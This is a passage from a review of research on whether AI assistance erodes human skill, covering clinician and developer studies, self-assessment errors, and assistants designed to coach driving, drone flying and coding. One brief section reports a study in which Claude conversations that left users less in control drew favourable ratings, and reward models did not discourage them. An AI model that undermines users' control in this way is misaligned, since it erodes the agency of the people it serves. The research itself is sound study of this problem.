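| Airline flying | About 18,000 hours | Most of a career | Quick for steering, slower for navigation | Some steering, almost no unaided navigation | Steering mostly intact, thinking tasks weaker |
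| Customer support | From beginners to experts | Months | Customer replies, often within minutes | Agents still chose what to send | Higher than before AI |

The clearest difference between the call-centre agents and the professionals is that the agents were still learning, while the professionals already knew the job. A beginner can learn a lot from expert replies, but a doctor with 28 years of experience has little to learn from a box drawn around a polyp. The agents also received faster feedback and did different work, so these records cannot show which difference mattered. AI improved the results of the less experienced Norwegian doctors, but the improvement did not last, so inexperience alone does not guarantee a lasting gain. A suggested reply contains everything an agent needs to say, whereas a box shows where a polyp is without showing how to search for the next one.

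Longer exposure to automation did not always go with worse performance. The pilots had used automation for most of their careers and could still steer, while the Polish doctors' results fell within three months. Gradual forgetting is an unlikely explanation for such a quick fall, which is another reason to suspect changes in attention, patients or workload.

The pilots also show that one person can keep some skills and lose others under the same automation. Huang and Vishnoi's main model gives each person a single skill that decays at one speed, Δ. To fit the aviation evidence, it would need a low Δ for steering and a higher one for keeping track of the flight. For the billing programmer, tracing a fault through several files is probably more like keeping track of a flight than steering. She might still write correct lines of code long after becoming slow at finding out why an invoice was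 wrong, so a test of short coding exercises could miss the loss.

Her employer could look for it as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did. Each time the coding assistant goes down, the company could record how long its programmers take to trace a fault and compare this with how long similar faults took before the assistant was introduced. Programmers who joined after that would have no earlier record, and some might put off difficult faults until the assistant was back. To avoid both problems, the company could give everyone the same planted fault during a scheduled outage and repeat the exercise with a new one every few months.

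## What workers report, and how well they judge their own skill

Few employers schedule outages of AI tools to test their staff. Asking workers how AI has changed their work is much cheaper, but their answers are useful evidence about skill only if they can tell when their own skill has changed.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three times they had used it, which gave 936 usable examples. One teacher had made a picture for a talk on hand washing, and a trader had asked for ways to improve his trading skills. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own.

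People reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Overall, they said that thinking critically took less effort with AI than without it.

These answers cannot show that anyone's ability to think critically declined, because Lee and colleagues did not test that ability, had no earlier measurements and surveyed nobody who worked without AI. The link with confidence could also arise because some tasks are easy. Someone who asks a chatbot to put a list in alphabetical order will trust it and think little, but would not have thought much without AI either. Even if people do check less because they trust the AI, that could be complacency rather than lost skill.

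The survey is more informative about why people did not think critically. Some were short of time or considered it outside their job. Others did not know enough about the subject to improve the AI's answer. Only the last reason concerns skill, and those people may have lacked the knowledge before they used AI.

### What clinicians fear

In June 2026, Scientific American reported that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the research firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March. Ipsos asked how concerned they were about "deskilling". It also asked patients, 68% of whom were concerned, so doctors who expressed concern may have been thinking of the profession rather than their own skills. Wolters Kluwer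 also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that its report lists among the trusted sources for checking AI.

The level of concern varies between surveys. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) describes an American Medical Association survey in which 88% of physicians were concerned about skill erosion. HIT Consultant reported another in which 53% of nurses feared an erosion of "clinical decision-making skills". Differences in wording and respondents could account for much of this gap.

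Many of these clinicians were predicting a loss of skill, because they had not used AI long enough to have experienced one. Wolters Kluwer found that 74% of doctors used AI at work at least weekly in 2026, up from 38% a year earlier, so about half of the weekly users had probably started within the past year.

In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Clinicians can be this confident and still worry about deskilling if they expect the loss to come later or to affect their colleagues. Wolters Kluwer did not test whether they could judge the answers correctly, and in experiments even very experienced radiologists have followed wrong suggestions.

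### Why people might not notice

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that an AI assistant can hide the loss of skill from the person losing it. A surgeon who gives up surgery knows that she is out of practice, but one who operates with an AI assistant may conclude that her skills are as sharp as ever, because she is still operating and her patients are still recovering. The assistant now recognizes the anatomy and suggests the technique, so she has stopped practising parts of the task that she cannot easily observe.

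Learners also have difficulty judging their own skill. They may mistake the ease of assisted work for understanding, and they have never done the task well alone, so they have no earlier performance to compare with.

This argument is theoretical. Macnamara and colleagues collected no data to test it, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The argument is most convincing when the assistant acts before the person has tried. A surgeon who makes her own plan before seeing the assistant's will notice if her planning gets worse.

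Scientific American describes a case that is consistent with the argument. A group of accountants had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. By the time it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case would be stronger evidence if someone had asked the accountants beforehand whether they could still do those tasks.

Studies of learning offer more direct evidence. Students in the Turkish mathematics trial did not notice that the unrestricted chatbot had set them back. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites older research in which learners who practised with support that was missing from the test overestimated how well they understood the material.

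*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People using AI scored about 3 points higher than a baseline taken from test norms, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The experiment does not show that AI caused the overestimate, since people often overrate themselves without it. The scores they misjudged were also ones they earned with AI's help.

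### The speedup illusion

People also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,237 US adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist, explaining how to boil an egg and summarizing an article. One group of 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, alone and with help from either AI or another person. The other 836 did the tasks, alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

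AI made no significant difference to how long tasks took overall, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder ones. People had expected it to save 68.5 seconds per task. Almost all of the error came from their predictions about working with AI, which took 58 seconds longer than they expected. Their predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, partly because they had to read its long and difficult answers.

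AI made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale of effort. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, though they did not test this explanation directly. All the tasks took less than five minutes, so writing a prompt used a large share of the time. The result may not hold for a task that takes a day.

In one of the three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) then tested whether experience corrects the mistake. They assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The people who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. In a separate study in the same paper, AI had made easy tasks about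 ten seconds slower.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, crediting an assistant with time it does not save would push more people towards the low-skill end state.

However, misjudging an assistant's speed is different from misjudging one's own skill, and these people judged their own unaided speed well. They probably did such tasks alone all the time. Someone who had not worked alone for a year would have less recent experience to judge from.

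### Developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR found a larger error among professionals in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing reported bugs, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

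For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to these times:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers still believed after the study that AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. Economists and machine-learning researchers were even further off, having forecast savings of 39% and 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts the developers' estimate. Fewer than half of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the study. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models.

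The finding of a slowdown is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings are probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This comparison describes reluctance, which can begin long before any loss of skill.

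Developers seem to know something about which tasks suit AI, even when they misjudge the total benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier study. If so, people can correct their estimates when they see measurements.

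### What usage logs add

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording what people do. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used logs from JetBrains programming software from October 2022 to October 2024. The logs contain about 152 million actions by 800 developers. Half used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half never used it. The researchers separately surveyed 62 developers who had used AI.

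| | What surveyed developers said about the effect of AI | Monthly trend in logs, AI users | Monthly trend in logs, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 82% felt more productive | +587 characters typed | +75 |
| Editing | 44% edited more, 50% saw no change | +102 deletions | +7.6 |
| Outside code | 37% used more, 19% less | +1 paste | +0.4 |
| Switching context | 26% switched more, 21% less | +6.4 returns to the window | −7.6 |

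After two years, the average AI user was returning to the programming window about 150 more times a month, or about seven more times per working day. Few people would notice a change that gradual, and more than half of those surveyed said that AI had not changed how often they switched.

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways they often don't notice. The evidence is indirect, because the logs and the survey answers came from different people. The AI users were also more active in general, and some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT in a browser. The logs don't show a loss of practice, at least in typing, since AI users typed more over time. They also don't record who worked out the solution.

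Logs from coding agents come closer to measuring delegation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's study of its agent, Claude Code, found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust such a tool are likely to give it up early.

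A survey can easily miss this kind of change. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 developers twice and found no clear change in how often they used AI. The billing programmer would have answered "daily" both when the assistant was completing single lines and when it was writing, testing and fixing whole functions, so only a record of the work she handed over would show the difference.

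Neither logs nor ordinary surveys show whether she knows what she can still do alone. To find out, her employer could ask her to predict her score just before an unaided test:

error in self-judgement = predicted unaided score − actual unaided score

Suppose a worker predicts she will score 80 on a test when she starts using the assistant, and she does. A year later, she predicts 80 on an equally hard test but scores 55. She has lost 25 points of skill without noticing. If she had predicted 55, the loss would have been just as large, but she could have decided to practise.

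### Why ratings may miss the loss

Developers who train assistants on users' ratings depend on users to notice what is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Claude, including some that could leave users less in control in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also did not reliably discourage such replies. The paper notes that people may simply want to defer to the assistant. Losing control in this sense is also broader than losing a skill, so the result is only suggestive evidence about deskilling.

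Even if people judged themselves well, skill loss would be hard to detect from their ratings, because it builds up over many sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delegating 500 fixes in a year lowers the billing programmer's score on an unaided test by 20 points. That is an average of 0.04 points per fix, too little for her to notice when she rates each one, though she notices at once that the fix works and took little effort. A rating at the end of the year would help only if she had worked without the assistant in the meantime and seen how she did.

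## Assistants built to teach driving and drone flying while they help

Developers of driving assistants can measure drivers' skill directly instead of relying on users' ratings. A lap of a simulated race track takes about two minutes, so researchers can time a driver alone, let her practise with an assistant, and time her alone again. This makes driving and flying convenient for testing assistants that aim to improve what people can do without them. Few of the people in these experiments were experts, so the results mainly concern never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place) and are weak evidence on whether an assistant can keep experts from losing skill.

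### Steering together

Shared control means blending a person's commands with a machine's to steer a vehicle or robot. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, divide the machine's job into predicting what the person wants and deciding how far to combine its own command with hers. The usual combination is a weighted average:

executed action = α × assistant's action + (1 − α) × person's action

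When the weight α is 0, the person has full control, and when it is 1, the assistant does. If a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees for a bend that needs 30, the assistant steers at 30, and α is 0.8, the car steers at 26 degrees and gets round the bend. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from people's corrections, uses the same formula.

Choosing α is hard. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), the right value depends on the task, the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is. Researchers have mostly designed the assistance to help the user and robot succeed together. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell had a robot minimize the expected remaining cost of the task. People finished faster and with less input than with an ordinary blending method,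 but their ratings were mixed because they had less control.

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, limited how often the assistant could override the person, using either a fixed budget of interventions or a penalty for each one. Such an assistant leaves the person more of the work, but it still intervenes where their mistakes would reduce the reward most, which may be where they most need practice.

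Blending can also keep a person from noticing her mistakes. The driver who turned the wheel 10 degrees sees the car go round the bend, so she may conclude that 10 degrees was enough.

### Letting some mistakes through

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Bragg and Brunskill (2020) proposed "learning-compatible performance support", help that also lets people learn a task or maintain a skill. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, uses Q-values, each of which is the total reward to expect after a particular action in a particular situation.

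*Proximal State Nudging* describes an assistant that compares the Q-values of the learner's action and the expert's. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the assistant may substitute the expert's action, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is larger. Suppose the expert's action is worth 100 points. The assistant would allow an action worth 97, so the learner would see the effect of her small mistake, but it would usually override one worth 40.

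Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with a high level of support in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task. However, the algorithm needs nearly correct Q-values, which are hard to obtain for a task such as driving. It also assumes that the learner improves by updating Q-values of her own, as some computer programs do but people may not. How much a mistake hurts performance is also a poor guide to how much someone can learn from it, since a beginner may gain nothing from repeating a minor mistake that she doesn't understand.

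### Fading the help

A simpler approach is to reduce the help over time. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a steering wheel that a driver and an automatic system turned together, so the driver could feel how the system was steering. They randomly assigned 48 people to train with no help, full help or fading help. Under full help, the system cancelled the driver's force on the wheel. Fading help started the same way, then decreased after a good run and increased after a poor one. Limits on the help brought it down to zero by the end.

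Everyone drove eight runs alone, 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more runs alone. The scores are out of 100.

| Training | Alone, before | Late in training | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43 | About 70 | 68 |
| Full help | 39 | About 95 | 63 |
| Fading help | 50 | About 85 | 87 |

The drivers with full help scored highest in training and lowest afterwards, although their final scores did not differ significantly from those of drivers who trained alone. The group whose help was gradually reduced started somewhat ahead, but it also gained 37 points, compared with 24 or 25 in the other groups.

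The fading group's advantage may have come partly from familiarity with unassisted driving. That group finished training without help, whereas the full-help group went straight from a self-steering wheel to steering unaided. Shen and colleagues saw signs of confusion and late turns after that switch. A test a week later would show how much of the gap was temporary.

### Steering learners towards useful practice

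Fading help changes how much the assistant does from one run to the next. *Proximal State Nudging* (May 2026) also changes where on the track the learner practices. It builds on the "zone of proximal development", psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the gap between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help.

Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, had already used this gap to decide whether a racing driver should first practise steering, braking or the throttle. They compared the driver's performance with and without help and picked the control with the largest difference. For five minutes, the driver had full control of it while the assistant mostly handled the other two. Drivers coached this way cut their lap times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for drivers who practised alone.

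*Proximal State Nudging* applies the same idea to states. In racing, a state is the car's position, direction and speed. The method estimates how "learnable" each state is:

learnability = expected reward from this state with help − expected reward from it without help

A small model learns to predict this difference from recorded attempts, and the method rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The assistant then compares several possible paths from the learner's current state and gives each one a score:

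score = 0.5 × average learnability along the path + 0.5 × task reward

The assistant guides the driver along the path with the highest score. It may take her wide into a bend if she has more to learn from recovering there, whereas an ordinary racing assistant would keep her on the fastest line.

Finally, the assistant reduces its share of the steering where learnability is high:

α used = α × (1 − learnability)

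If α is normally 0.8, it falls to 0.2 in a state with a learnability of 0.75. Because the learner then does most of the steering, she can connect the car's movements to her own actions. Ideally, the assistant re-estimates learnability as she improves, so that it stops sending her to bends she has mastered.

### States that are too hard

*Proximal State Nudging* argues that very easy and very hard states will both get low scores because help makes little difference in either. This is true of easy states, but it is true of hard ones only if the learner would fail even with help. Some hypothetical rewards show the problem.

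| Situation | With help | Without help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Bend the learner sometimes manages | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Bend far beyond the learner, but easy for the assistant | 85 | 5 | 80 |
| Spin that nobody can recover from | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The bend far beyond the learner's ability gets the highest score, although she would probably learn more from the bend she sometimes manages. If we divide the differences by 100 to get learnability, the rule for reducing help would have the assistant do most of the steering on the straight road (α = 0.76), where she needs no help, and very little on the hardest bend (α = 0.16), where she is most likely to crash.

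How often this happens depends on how much the assistant can make up for the student's mistakes. In a test with simulated students landing a spacecraft, α was only 0.1, and the method did give low scores to states far from the landing pad. In the studies with people, α was 0.8, so an expert controller could have gotten a beginner through much harder situations.

Some evidence supports the measure. Srivastava and colleagues asked a professional racing coach which control each of 20 drivers should practise first. For the ten who had received strong help (α = 0.8), choices based on the difference matched the coach's more than 90% of the time. Agreement was much lower when the calculation left out how drivers did with help. But the coach was choosing among three broad skills and said that most drivers needed to work on the throttle before the brakes, so this agreement does not show that the measure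 can pick the right bend to practise at the right speed.

A more direct measure would be how much a learner's unaided driving improves after she practises in a given state. Measuring this would take many more tests, because each practice session also changes the learner.

### Two driving studies

In the spacecraft test, simulated students trained with *Proximal State Nudging* performed better on their own than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, with ordinary blending or without help. The researchers then ran two driving-simulator studies with 30 people each, mostly university students. In each study, one group of ten practised with *Proximal State Nudging*, another with ordinary blended control and a third alone.

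In the racing study, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much after *Proximal State Nudging* as after ordinary blending, but significantly more after unaided practice than after either. The *Proximal State Nudging* group made larger gains in smoothness and in similarity to an expert's driving, and had less than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone.

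The researchers suggest that people practising alone concentrated on lap time and neglected the rest of good driving. That is possible, but the instructions told everyone to improve their lap time. A simpler explanation is that these drivers spent both practice laps in full control, which is also how the researchers tested them. If crashes have no consequences, as in a simulator, a learner who wants a faster lap would probably do better practising alone. The case for the method is stronger where crashes during practice are expensive or dangerous.

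In the parking study, people parked twice alone, practised four times and then parked alone four more times, twice from the familiar angle and twice from a new one. The *Proximal State Nudging* group improved more than the other two groups in parking time and collisions, but the differences were clear mainly at the new angle. There, its gain was more than seven times that of ordinary blending, though such a ratio can be large just because the smaller gain was close to zero.

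The result at the unfamiliar angle is still encouraging, because it suggests that people learned something general about parking. One of them said, "I came to better understand where I should turn my wheel." People who had practised alone were more likely to describe getting used to the steering's sensitivity.

The *Proximal State Nudging* group also had fewer collisions during practice than people who practised alone, but ordinary blending was even safer. With ten people per group and several outcomes, some of the differences in both studies could be due to chance.

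The studies did not test every part of the method. To avoid delays, the researchers estimated learnability in advance from other beginners' attempts (50 for racing and 272 for parking) and kept the estimates fixed for the whole hour. Two drivers in the same place at the same speed therefore got the same learnability score, even if one had already mastered that bend. The paper's full title mentions reducing "skill atrophy", but the researchers ran all the tests in the same session as the practice and left long-term retention to future work.

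### A coach with a different reward

*Proximal State Nudging* still gives the assistant credit for doing well on the task during practice. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Learning to Coach, a method that removes that credit.

They reject the shared reward of assistance games because they think a learner and a coach want different things during a lesson. The learner wants to fly well now and will accept help. The coach should care how well she will fly later without help, even if that means letting her hit a gate today. They therefore define a non-cooperative "Coaching Game", in which the learner and the coach have separate rewards.

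A shared reward could also include the learner's future skill, but the assistant would then have to work out how much she values it. In the Coaching Game, the designer decides that skill is the goal. This is reasonable for someone who has signed up for flying lessons, but a photographer who only wants a picture from her drone might not welcome a coach that lets her crash it.

The coach's reward is the "value of independence", which is the reward the learner would expect to collect if the coach left now and never came back:

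value of independence = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], with no help from now on

As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. A bend where the learner fails alone but succeeds with help has high learnability but a low value of independence. *Proximal State Nudging* favours such bends for practice, while *Learning to Coach* rewards the assistant once the learner no longer needs help there.

The value of independence also depends on where the drone is. A coach could raise that value by lining the drone up with the next gate, which would make the next few seconds easier without teaching the learner anything. Wang and colleagues therefore average over a fixed set of starting positions, so that only the learner's skill, k, can change the result.

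### A simulated learner

Training a coach takes far more practice flights than people could provide, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs on simulated learners. They first trained an expert program to fly the course. Each simulated learner copies the expert's action with a random error that shrinks as the learner's skill, k, rises from 0 to 1. At each moment, the coach chooses how to blend the expert's commands with the learner's, separately for each direction of control.

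The learner's skill can change after each success or failure, such as a collision. After a success, k may rise, fall or stay the same, and after a failure it may rise or stay the same. If skill never falls, the chance of improvement is:

chance that k rises = q × (chance after a success) + (1 − q) × (chance after a failure)

Here q is the probability that the attempt succeeds, which the coach can raise by helping. Wang and colleagues assume that beginners learn most from successes and that failures become more useful as people improve. As an invented example, suppose a beginner has a 30% chance of improving after a success and a 10% chance after a failure. If help raises q from 0.2 to 0.9, her overall chance of improving rises from 14% to 28%. Now suppose a skilled pilot has a 10% chance of improving after a success and a 30% chance after a failure. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers his overall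 chance from 18% to 12%, so the coach should help him less.

Computing the value of independence during training would mean simulating, again and again, what would happen if the coach left. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, the change in skill:

coach's reward = k now − k one step earlier

These rewards add up to the total improvement. If k goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the coach receives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

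Wang and colleagues prove that the substitute is directionally correct under certain conditions. If greater skill never makes people worse on their own, and one coach is at least as likely as another to raise skill at every skill level, then the first coach achieves at least as high a value of independence over time. The proof also assumes that skill never falls, so it leaves out deskilling. Wang and colleagues say that including deskilling would require further conditions.

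The larger uncertainty is whether people learn like the simulated learners. Wang and colleagues chose the direction of each effect because it made sense for teaching, and varied the rates during training so that the coach would suit different people. They did not estimate those rates from real pilots. The trained coach gives beginners more help than it gives skilled pilots. This follows largely from the assumptions, so it is not independent evidence that beginners need more help.

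The simulator also leaves out two kinds of over-reliance. The chance that skill changes depends on the learner's skill and the outcome, but not directly on how much of the flying the coach did, so a beginner whom the coach steers through every gate could improve as fast as one who does the steering herself. The simulated learner also doesn't try less hard when help is available.

### The drone study

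Wang and colleagues tested the coach in a drone-racing simulator with 33 people in three groups of 11. Most were beginners. Each person flew two laps alone, 15 laps with an assistant over about 40 minutes, and two more laps alone. The course had 12 gates, and the screen showed the view from the drone's camera.

One comparison group had help that faded over time, based on Shen and colleagues' system. Wang and colleagues say this help followed a fixed schedule regardless of skill, although the original system also adjusted to each driver's latest score. The other comparison group had an assistant that changed the pilot's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and complete the course. All three groups got the same spoken advice and visual cues.

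Learning to Coach could not observe skill directly, so it estimated k for each gate from how quickly the person flew through that part of the course. Every three laps, it also included a lap without help to get a cleaner measurement.

| Assistant | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fading help | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.0 (p = 0.027) |
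| Minimal corrections | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The p-values in the table compare each group with its own earlier flying, so they show that people who had Learning to Coach improved, but not that this coach was better than the others. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, so the differences could be due to chance. The estimated advantages were medium to large, so a bigger trial is worth running.

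Nobody practised without an assistant, so the 27.9% includes whatever people would have gained from 40 minutes of flying by themselves. In the racing study, practice without an assistant produced the largest gain in lap time. Wang and colleagues also did not test anyone on a later day.

The people flying "alone" still had some automation. Learning all four controls in 40 minutes would have been too hard, so the participants only steered, while the system managed the thrust and the forward and backward tilt. The study does not show whether they could have flown the drone using all four controls themselves.

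### What each method must know about the learner

| Method | Information about the learner | Assumption about learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bragg and Brunskill | How much worse her action is than the expert's | She learns by updating the value of each action |
| Shen and colleagues | Her score on the last run | She improves as help fades along an S-shaped curve |
| *Proximal State Nudging* | How well people do from each state, with and without help | She learns most where help makes the most difference |
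| Wang and colleagues | Her current skill at each gate | Success and failure change skill at rates the designers chose |

Fading help needs the least information and is the only one of these methods that has clearly beaten both full help and unaided practice on an overall score. *Proximal State Nudging* doesn't specify how a person's skill changes, and instead relies on a guess about which states teach the most. Learning to Coach can plan further ahead because it predicts future skill, but it is also the most vulnerable to errors in those predictions.

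All four methods also need an expert at the task, and an expert that performs well can still be hard to learn from. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their expert only for flying the course successfully, it flew fast but pointed and turned the drone in ways beginners found hard to follow. The researchers added rewards for facing the next gate and avoiding extreme speed so that people could imitate it.

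### From steering to code and diagnosis

*Proximal State Nudging* suggests that its method could also be used for AI-assisted coding, and Wang and colleagues see coding agents as a natural target for theirs. Several parts of these methods would have to change for coding.

Blending would fail in work such as diagnosis, because there is nothing useful between pneumonia and heart failure, whereas the average of two steering angles is another steering angle. *Proximal State Nudging* proposes that a coding assistant could instead vary how much it writes, from a single token (a word or part of one) to a line or a whole function. This is a workable substitute, though even a short piece of help can give away the whole solution. For example, one line may be all the billing programmer needs to fix a rounding fault.

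Help with diagnosis is also harder to withdraw than help with driving. A driving assistant can stop steering just before a bend and leave the driver to take over. But once an assistant has named a diagnosis, the doctor cannot reason as if she had not seen it. The assistant would therefore have to decide whether to withhold its diagnosis before knowing how well she would do alone.

Estimating learnability requires many attempts from similar starting points. Drivers pass the same bend on every lap, but the billing programmer may never see the same fault twice. The assistant's developer would need to group faults by the skill needed to fix them, such as reading an error message or following a value through several files. If the grouping were wrong, the programmer would practice the wrong skill.

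Learning to Coach requires a clear sign, soon after each attempt, of whether it succeeded. Drone flying provides one, because the drone either hits the gate or flies through it. But a program can pass its tests and still produce wrong invoices months later, and a doctor may never hear about a growth she missed. An assistant that treated every accepted answer as a success would credit people with skill they did not have.

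The simulated learner would also need to be replaced. Random misses plausibly describe unsteady steering, but a programmer who misunderstands when a function runs will make the same mistake every time, and more practice may only make her more confident in it. To choose a useful hint, the assistant would need some idea of what she believes, not just a single number for her skill.

Finally, these methods rely on letting people fail. A crash in a simulator sets the learner back a few seconds, but a doctor cannot leave a patient untreated for practice. She could work through old cases whose outcomes are known, and the billing programmer could trace faults in a copy of the system that sends no invoices. Either could also do every few cases without the assistant, like the unaided lap in the drone study, and compare the results over time.

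## Training and instructing language models to preserve competence

A driving assistant can let a learner do more of the steering, and a coding assistant can stop sooner so that the programmer writes more of the program. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

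### Stopping at the next decision

The Empower method is meant to fix a common annoyance with coding assistants. An assistant suggests a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and she then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong guess about what she wanted. The assistant could ask her first, but frequent questions would interrupt her work. Empower needs no questions or ratings because it learns from existing programs.

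Training starts by cutting a program at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each token after the cut was, given the code before it. The method multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four tokens have these probabilities:

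| Token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.19 |

The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer, because the program could plausibly continue in several ways at that point.

Ellis and colleagues write the threshold as 2^(−η), so 0.5 corresponds to η = 1. In their simulations, η was 0.32, which gives a threshold of about 0.80, and the assistant in this example would stop after two tokens. In their study with people, η was 4, which gives a threshold of about 0.06, and the assistant would write all four tokens, including the one that was a real choice. They used this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

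The assistant can also stop where there is nothing to decide, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as the stretch of text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product falls below 0.5 at the fourteenth token.

The method takes its name from empowerment, the measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. For a programmer, the relevant quantity is:

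I(her next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(her next token | text so far)

I, the mutual information, measures how much her next token reveals about the text that follows. H, the entropy, measures how hard that token is to predict. If everyone would write the same token at that point, H is close to zero, so her choice can't have much influence and the assistant may as well write it. But an unpredictable token is not always an important choice. Naming a variable "total" rather than "amount" changes the text wherever the name appears, but the program runs the same.

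### What the tests of Empower measured

In the simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. On average, it solved 192% more problems with Empower than with an assistant trained on stretches of code chosen without regard to predictability. The "human" programs used for training also came from a language model, and nobody had removed the incorrect ones.

One of the measures in these simulations gives each correct program a score that falls with the programmer's effort:

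score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program of 300 tokens scores 0.86 if the programmer writes all of it and 0.97 if she only reads what the assistant wrote. This is a reasonable way to measure saved effort, but it lowers the score when she practices by writing the code herself.

Eighteen people then tried Empower on a Python problem. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 with the same model without the training, in random order. The comparison model was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

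| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 (78%) | 4 (22%) |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

In this small study, people preferred Empower to the untrained model (p = 0.015), even though it made 38% fewer suggestions. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, Empower contributed about 730 characters per person and the untrained model about 1,690. More people (61%) also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, though that could easily be chance.

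The study did not measure skill. No participant worked unaided after using the assistants, and because everyone used both, a final test could not have separated their effects.

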